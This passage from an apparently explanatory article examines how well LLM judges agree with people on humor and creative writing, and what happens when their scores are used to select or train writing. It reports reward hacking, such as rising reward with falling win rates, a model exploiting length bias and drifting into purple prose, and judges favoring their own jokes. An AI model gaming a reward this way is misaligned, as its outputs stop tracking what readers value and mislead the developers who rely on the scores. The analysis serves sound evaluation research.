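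The low correlations may be due to noise in the human rankings as much as to poor judging. With 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 before it is unlikely to be chance, and only five of the 27 did. Four of those five were for wild ideas, which is some evidence that the judges and the professionals shared a standard there. Splitting the professionals into two random halves and correlating their rankings would give a useful baseline. If the halves also had a correlation of around 0.3, no judge could be expected to do much better.

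Among the professionals, Americans favored o3, while Australian and British participants tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, though the differences between countries were small. A judge that often ranks o3 first may therefore disagree with the combined panel but still be close to the American professionals' preferences.

### Jokes about news headlines

*HumorRank* seems to show much better agreement. Its main judge, Llama 3.3 70B, compared 25,200 pairs of jokes by nine models. Qwen 2.5 72B judged the same pairs and chose the same winner 82.9% of the time. On each of the two sets of prompts, the two judges' rankings agreed on the order of 34 of the 36 pairs of models (a Kendall correlation of 0.889).

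According to the judges, the nine models varied much more in ability than the marketing models did. On the headline prompts, with Llama as the judge, GPT-5 won 84.0% of its comparisons and the small Qwen 2.5 7B won only 6.5%. Models this far apart are easy to rank consistently. The close agreement is also between two LLM judges, which might share a preference that people don't have.

In a separate check, three master's students with some background in humor or language research judged 90 pairs of jokes without knowing which models had written them. Agreement among the students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.42, and it was 0.43 with the Llama judge included. For two of the students, agreement with Llama did not differ significantly from their agreement with each other (p = 0.81).

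This does not prove that Llama and the students were equivalent. With 90 pairs and agreement of around 70%, the standard error of the difference between two agreement rates is about 7 points if the rates are independent, so the test could easily miss a true difference of 10 points. To show equivalence, researchers would have to choose a tolerable difference, perhaps 5 points, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin of zero. That would take at least 650 pairs under the same assumptions.

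The alphas themselves may also be misleading. According to *HumorRank*, the label for each vote was the winning model. If nine models' names are equally common as labels, two labels drawn at random differ 8/9 of the time. But two people flipping coins over the same pair of jokes differ only half the time, because they have only two names to choose from. Their alpha would be

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{0.5}{0.889} = 0.44$$

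which is slightly higher than the students' 0.42. The same coding could explain the puzzling alpha of 0.41 in HumorGen, by the same researchers, where the three volunteers agreed little more often than chance.

If the labels instead recorded only which of the two jokes won, an alpha of 0.42 would mean that two students agreed on about 71% of pairs. The figures for the whole tournament, 82.9% agreement and an alpha of 0.66, fit this second kind of coding. The raw percentages for the 90 pairs would show whether the students agreed more often than chance.

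Even good agreement on these 90 pairs would not test the ranking directly. Nine models can be matched in 36 ways, so each matchup gets an average of 2.5 comparisons, which is far too few to show which of two similar models people prefer.

*HumorRank* also describes judges that the researchers rejected for favoring their own jokes. In a trial with five headlines, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each picked their own jokes in 87.5% of comparisons. For Gemini, this looks like favoritism, because Llama picked Gemini's jokes only 62.6% of the time on the full set of headlines. The evidence against GPT-5 is much weaker, since Llama picked GPT-5's jokes 84.0% of the time.

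Llama ranked its own jokes eighth out of nine, but it could still have overrated them, since a weak model's jokes might deserve an even lower rank. On the headline prompts, Llama picked its own jokes in 21.8% of their comparisons and Qwen picked them in 19.8%, so any favoritism compared with Qwen was small.

### Leaderboards judged by models and by people

Leaderboards for creative writing use both people and language models as judges. On Arena (2026), the public votes on models' responses. Its creative-writing ranking of November 22, 2026 covers 425 models and about 1.5 million votes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first (rated 1,525), and Google's Gemini 4 Argon is second (1,521). Claude 3 Opus is 263rd, so its captions are a poor guide to what the best current models can write.

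The top models have very similar ratings. On the usual rating scale, Claude Fable 5.2 should win about 55% of votes against Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is tenth with a rating of 1,490. An LLM judge would reverse their order if its errors favored Gemini by more than 5 percentage points on balance, as in the example with X and Y.

Seven of the models in *HumorRank* also appear on Arena, which allows a rough comparison. The first column gives their places on the headline prompts with the Llama judge, and the second gives their places in the November creative-writing ranking.

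| Model | *HumorRank*, of 9 | Arena, of 425 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 138 or 163 |
| Kimi K2 | 2 | 150 or 164 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 61 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 238 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 6 | 276 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7 | 243 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 267 |

(A model has two places if the ranking lists several plausible versions of it.) The rank correlation is between 0.75 and 0.79, depending on which versions are used. The same three models are at the top of both lists, but in a different order. The judge's ratings imply that GPT-5 would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro about 75% of the time, while the public ranks Gemini well above GPT-5. Some of the difference may come from the task, because a model can be good at short jokes and worse at stories.

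EQ-Bench's creative-writing leaderboard uses an LLM judge instead of public votes, but its developers have long used Arena as a reference. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes an earlier test of judges, in which each judge scored writing by 19 models on 36 criteria. The results included the correlation between each judge's scores and the models' Arena ratings. This correlation measures agreement on the order of models, so a judge could do well by recognizing the polished prose of strong models, even if it couldn't tell one model's best story from its worst.

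LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* lists a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings for Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of 500 difficult prompts judged by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. But those prompts also cover software engineering and mathematics, where people can often agree on which answer is correct, so the figure doesn't show that the same judges would match human rankings on creative writing alone.

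Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters, reports much worse results for EQ-Bench. It found that the leaderboard's judge, based on Claude 3.7, agreed with expert writers "as little as 43%" of the time. This is presumably the lowest of several figures, so the typical rate may be higher. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that automatic judges are inadequate.

One of its examples is still informative. The prompt asked for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Several experts unanimously preferred Gemini 3 Flash's story to one by the model then in second place on EQ-Bench. The other model's story had four metaphors in its first five sentences. The EQ-Bench judge rated that story better on seven of nine qualities, including coherence, but favored Gemini's on avoiding verbosity and "poetic overload". The judge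 apparently detected the fault that bothered the experts but gave it too little weight.

Different groups of people also rank models differently. Surge AI argues that many public voters compare two responses in a few seconds and so reward confident, polished prose. In more than 5,000 blind comparisons, Surge's expert writers ranked Gemini 3 Flash first, Gemini 3 Pro second and Claude Opus 4.5 third. In Arena's November ranking, Gemini 3 Flash is behind both of the others. Of the models in the marketing study, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks highest on Arena, but the professionals ranked it relatively low for campaign ideas. An LLM-judged leaderboard may therefore match one human ranking and contradict another.

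### Combining many LLM verdicts with a few human ones

A researcher who can afford a few hundred human verdicts can use them to correct the judge on the comparison that matters. One method is called prediction-powered inference. The judge compares all $N$ pairs of texts, and people also judge $n$ of these pairs, chosen at random. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the judge prefers the AI text in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ be the same for a reader. The estimate of how often readers prefer the AI text is

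$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the AI's overall win rate according to the judge, and the second corrects it by the average difference between reader and judge verdicts on the pairs both have seen.

Suppose a judge chooses the AI caption for 54% of 2,000 cartoons. On a random 200 of them, readers choose the AI caption 72 times (36%) and the judge chooses it 110 times (55%). The correction is 36 − 55 = −19 points, so the estimate of how often readers would choose the AI caption across all 2,000 cartoons is 54 − 19 = 35%. This correction doesn't require knowing why the judge overrates the AI captions or assuming that it errs equally in both directions.

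The method requires the 200 cartoons to be a random sample of the 2,000. If the researcher picked cartoons on which the AI caption was obviously bad, the correction would be wrong for the rest. The readers must also come from the intended audience, and the judge must keep the same prompt and settings throughout. If each reader judges many pairs, the researcher needs to account for the correlation between one person's answers when calculating the standard error. Human verdicts on one model's captions can correct the judge's verdicts on another model's only if the judge has the same bias for both.

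The simple version can be less precise than ignoring the judge. If both outcomes are about equally common, it helps only when the judge agrees with individual readers more than 75% of the time. Below that, the differences $y_i - f_i$ vary more than the readers' verdicts do. A refined version avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts a weight $\lambda$, which is smaller when they are less informative:

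$$\hat{\pi}_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right)$$

With the best weight and a very large number of LLM verdicts, $n$ human verdicts are worth

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 - r^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the readers'. When both outcomes are equally common for judge and readers, $r$ is twice the agreement rate minus one. This gives the following values.

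| Judge's agreement with one reader (%) | What 100 human verdicts are worth |
|---|---|
| 60 | 104 |
| 70 | 119 |
| 77.5 | 143 |
| 90 | 278 |

For humor, disagreement among readers limits the benefit. If every pair of captions split readers 70 to 30, unlimited verdicts from a judge that always predicted the majority's choice would be worth only 19 extra human verdicts for every 100 collected.

Researchers can also use the error-rate formula if they measure $a$ and $b$ on the right kind of comparison, such as AI captions against human ones. But the formula magnifies sampling error. When both rates are 77.5%, it divides the judge's win rate by 0.55, so a standard error of 5.2 points becomes 9.5 points, even before allowing for uncertainty in the rates themselves. When both are 60%, it divides by 0.2, which multiplies the standard error by five.

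Comparing closely matched models therefore still requires many human verdicts. If readers prefer one model's captions 55% of the time, about 400 independent human verdicts are needed for its lead to reach two standard errors. A judge that agrees with individual readers 70% of the time would reduce that number to about 336.

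## Using a judge's scores to select and train writing

Suppose a judge gives top marks to any caption that contains a certain catchphrase, and one caption in 50 contains it. In a test on random pairs, the catchphrase turns up in only 4% of comparisons, so the flaw barely affects the judge's accuracy. But if a model writes 50 captions for each cartoon and the judge picks the best, it will pick one with the catchphrase 64% of the time. A model trained on the judge's scores could learn to put the catchphrase in every caption.

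Selection and training are harder tests of a judge than agreement on a fixed set of texts, because both favor high-scoring texts, including those the judge overrates. Even if a judge has no systematic bias, its top score exaggerates how much readers will like the text. If scores and readers' opinions are normally distributed, a judge that is right on 60% of random pairs has a correlation of about 0.31 with readers. The highest-scoring of 50 texts will typically score 2.25 standard deviations above average, but readers will find it only about 0.7 standard deviations better than average.

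In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N texts for the same prompt, and a judge's scores determine which to keep. The model does not change. In reinforcement learning on a reward model, the writing model produces texts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the writing model to make high-scoring texts more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the writing model on pairs of existing texts, without a reward model, making the text people preferred in each pair more likely relative to the other.

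### Captions by a small model

Zhang and colleagues tried all three methods on Mistral 7B, a small open model. They trained a reward model on pairs of human captions with clearly different average ratings, and it ranked 74% of such pairs correctly. For best-of-N, Mistral generated 50 captions per cartoon and the reward model selected ten. For each of 91 cartoons, GPT judges then compared these ten with ten human captions from the middle of the contest's ranking.

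| Version of Mistral 7B | Win rate, overall (%) | Win rate, best pick (%) | Variety in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained on captions | 25.8 | 12.6 | 0.53 |
| Best 10 of 50 | 35.7 | 10.4 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate human captions | 14.3 | 8.2 | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.7 | 13.2 | 0.60 |
| DPO | 31.3 | 30.2 | 0.71 |

Selection raised the overall win rate by about 10 points, which is between 1.5 and 2 standard errors, depending on how independent the judge's two verdicts on each cartoon are. The overall win rate also rose against the three stronger tiers of human captions, so the gain is probably real by this judge's verdicts. The fall in best pick is only four verdicts out of 182, so it is better described as no improvement.

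Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reward model picks out decent captions but no outstanding ones. That would explain the results, but the two win rates come from different judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which may have rated the selected captions differently.

The fall in variety is easier to explain, since ten captions that score high on one measure tend to share the features that raise that score. For the cartoon of aliens at a mall, one selected caption began "What do you call it when aliens invade your favorite mall?" and then gave the punchline. This is a recognizable joke, but it reads like a riddle rather than something one of the aliens would say.

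DPO did much better on best pick, beating untrained Mistral by at least three standard errors. In one of its captions, an alien had assumed that its species were "the only ones who knew how to pronounce" H&M. Zhang and colleagues think DPO may suit humor because it doesn't score new captions, which a reward model trained on human captions could misjudge. The DPO model also learned from many people's captions for each cartoon, which might explain its greater variety. But the researchers used the same GPT judges to choose the training settings, so the trained versions' win rates are probably somewhat inflated.

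### Rising reward and falling win rate

Reinforcement learning used the same reward model as best-of-N but did not improve on untrained Mistral. The figures from different points in training suggest why:

| Training step | Mean reward | Overall win rate against median captions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 17.0 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| 20 | 0.019 | 16.5 |
| 30 | 0.131 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 0.136 | 6.0 |
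| 50 | 0.259 | 5.0 |

(The win rate starts at 17.0% instead of 25.8% because this training used a simpler prompt.)

Between steps 10 and 50, the mean reward rose tenfold while the win rate fell from 24.7% to 5.0%. The win rate at step 10 was the highest of six measurements, so it may be partly luck, but the fall from the starting 17.0% to 5.0% is still more than 2.5 standard errors.

These win rates came from a GPT judge, and nobody asked people to compare captions from different stages of training. The results therefore show two automatic measures moving in opposite directions, but they don't measure a change in human preference. The captions probably did get worse, because the training optimized only for the reward model's scores and would have amplified any errors in them. But the GPT judge had also rated Claude's captions much more highly than people did, so it is unknown how much worse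 readers would find the later captions.

Best-of-N may have worked better because it could choose only from captions Mistral had already written. The reward model could rank those fairly well and still give high scores to odd captions that Mistral would hardly ever have written before training. Zhang and colleagues offer this explanation and add that changing a word or two can ruin a joke, which makes small errors in the reward more harmful.

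### Readers' verdicts on selected texts

In the LitBench experiment described earlier, readers compared the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest out of 64 AI-written stories. They chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring story 41% of the time. Fein and colleagues recruited 46 crowd workers for this test, and 10 to 13 of them judged each pair.

Comparing the best and worst of 64 stories is an easy test. If the reward model's scores are normally distributed, those two stories are about 4.7 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for two stories picked at random. Someone who uses best-of-64 to improve a writing model also wants to know whether readers prefer the selected story to a typical one. The gap between those scores is only half as large, so if preference grows steadily with the gap, readers would choose the selected story about 54%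 of the time. This is a modest gain for writing 64 stories, though extra stories may be inexpensive to generate.

The humor competition MWAHAHA let anyone on the internet rate the jokes entered. One entry, described in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026), generated 50 jokes for each assignment and used a model of human preferences to choose one. The model compares jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay and dark humor, using weights learned from people's votes. The entry came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish.

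The result shows that a system with automatic selection can do well with the public, but not how much the selection contributed. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 wrote the jokes through several rounds of brainstorming, and the system might have won even with jokes picked at random. Entering a random joke from each set of 50 as a second system would have separated the effect of the selection from that of the writing process.

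The choice of training votes could matter a lot. On pairs from a website where people compare AI-written jokes, Tikhonov and Ivanov's preference model was right 77% of the time after training on other votes from that site, but only 51% after training on Reddit votes. Using the Reddit-trained version to select jokes for that site's visitors would be little better than choosing at random.

### LLM judges as training rewards

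Several experiments have trained writing models on an automatic judge's scores and then asked people about the results. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival. An LLM judge gave each greeting a reward of 1 if it judged the greeting good and 0 if it did not.

To improve the judge's instructions, the researchers had another model write poor greetings that were hard to tell from good ones. When the judge made a mistake, a third model analyzed it and suggested how to revise the instructions. The finished judge correctly classified 85.5% of 2,000 greetings, half of which users had often clicked on and copied.

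Trained raters then scored the Qwen models' greetings on five qualities, including language and creativity. A greeting passed if its weighted average score was at least 2 out of 3.

| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | Common occasions, raters (%) | Common occasions, judge (%) | Other occasions, raters (%) | Other occasions, judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 56.0 | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| Imitating good greetings | 90.0 | 92.6 | 86.2 | 85.2 |
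| LLM judge as reward | 95.0 | 96.6 | 92.4 | 93.4 |

The raters confirmed the gains, with pass rates within 3 points of the judge's. Imitation alone reached 90.0% and 86.2%, so most of the improvement did not require a judge. The percentages are consistent with 500 greetings per condition, in which case the extra 5 to 6 points from using the judge would be about three standard errors.

This is good evidence that training on a judge's scores can work, at least for short texts with fairly clear conventions. But the raters were employees and interns, and a pass does not mean that a reader would prefer the greeting to another good one. A model that repeated one excellent New Year greeting every time would also get a perfect pass rate.

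In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue stories from an outline. Their reward model, which writes out its reasoning before choosing between two stories, agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 pairs. On 300 new prompts, human annotators preferred the continuations written after reinforcement learning 72.4% of the time and those from before it 17.5% of the time, with the rest tied.

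A weaker reward model, used to train another version, agreed with the screenwriters only 54.1% of the time. Annotators preferred stories from the version trained with the better reward model 62.7% of the time when the rest of the method was the same. So the better reward model was useful for training even though it was wrong on almost a third of pairs, and its accuracy seems to have mattered. But the screenwriters' taste shaped the training, so another audience might like the new stories less.

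### When the judge's favorite prose becomes a habit

A general-purpose LLM judge can also supply the reward for long stories. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, trained Qwen3.5 9B on scores from Gemini 3 Flash. For each prompt, the model wrote five stories and the judge scored them on a detailed list of strengths and faults. Each story's influence on training depended on how its reward compared with those of the other stories in the group:

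$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the story's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. A positive $A_i$ makes similar writing more likely, and a negative one less likely. Because the formula divides by $\sigma$, five stories with rewards of 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 have almost the same effect on training as five with rewards of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If a judge gives nearly equal scores, as the Llama judge did with short stories, its random errors can have as much influence as real differences in quality. The researchers added a human-written story to each group, partly to keep the rewards from becoming too similar.

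The researchers also corrected faults in the reward. Shorter stories scored too well because they had fewer sentences in which the judge could find a mistake, so the researchers reduced the reward for short outputs. Models trained toward the listed strengths produced purple prose, so the researchers added a penalty for it.

GPT-5.4, which had not supplied the training rewards, gave the trained model 52.1 on the same list of qualities, up from 18.5 before training. It gave Qwen3.5 27B, which is three times as large as the trained model, 42.8. Two annotators who did not know which model had written each text preferred the trained model to the original 67.5% of the time (95% interval 55% to 80%), counting ties as half. They preferred it to Qwen3.5 27B 51.2% of the time (41% to 61%).

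People therefore confirmed the improvement over the original model, but not the lead over the larger one. This doesn't clearly show that the LLM judges were wrong, because the annotators' prompts came from two other benchmarks, where LLM judges also scored the two models fairly close together. On one of these, the trained model scored 70.3 and the larger one 68.9. The percentages also appear to come from only 40 comparisons for each pair of models, which is too few to detect a small lead.

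The annotators' comments were more informative than the tie because they showed Rajendhran and colleagues which faults had survived training. The annotators liked the trained model's voice and atmosphere but found its language heavy, full of jargon and sometimes "try hard", despite the penalty. They also noticed contradictory details.

### Checks on the trained model's own writing

The most direct way to check whether training improved the writing is to collect new human votes on texts written before and after training, using new prompts and without showing voters which version is which. Votes on the old test set cannot reveal a habit the model acquired during training. If readers prefer the new version 60% of the time, about 100 independent votes are enough to put its lead at two standard errors. Several people should judge each pair, and there should be enough prompts that one lucky story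 has little effect.

A second judge is cheaper than human readers and can score versions throughout training. In the caption experiment, a developer looking only at the reward would have chosen step 50, while the GPT judge's scores favored step 10. But if the developer uses the second judge to decide when to stop, its score for the chosen version will probably be too high too, so the final comparison needs new prompts or human readers.

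A second judge also cannot reveal a mistake that both judges make. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compared sections of academic papers written by experts with versions written by GPT-5.6 and Opus 4.8. Direct pairwise judges preferred the models' versions 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. The study treats the experts' sections as better and warns that training on these preferences would encourage more AI-sounding prose.

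Its remedy was to adjust the scoring criteria on a separate set of expert-written sections until the experts' sections scored higher, and they also scored higher on test papers under the new criteria. These criteria might partly measure who wrote a text rather than how good it is. A model trained on them could learn to avoid signs of AI writing without becoming more interesting to read, so the result still needs to be tested with readers.

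Variety should be measured separately because a judge that sees one text at a time can't detect when a model repeats the same joke. A developer can have the model write ten texts for each prompt and compare their meanings, as Zhang and colleagues did with captions. A drop in variety is a warning sign, but an increase doesn't mean the writing has improved. Imitating human captions made Mistral's captions more varied, but the judge's overall win rate for them fell from 25.8% to 14.3%.

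*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested whether training makes models favor predictable prose, both as writers and as judges, by comparing untrained and trained versions of two model families. Training made the models' stories more predictable but did not make the models more likely to favor predictable stories when judging creativity. However, every trained judge failed a basic competence check when asked which story was more creative, while both untrained versions passed. A developer who wants less predictable stories therefore can't rely on asking such a judge which story is more creative, and should measure predictability separately.
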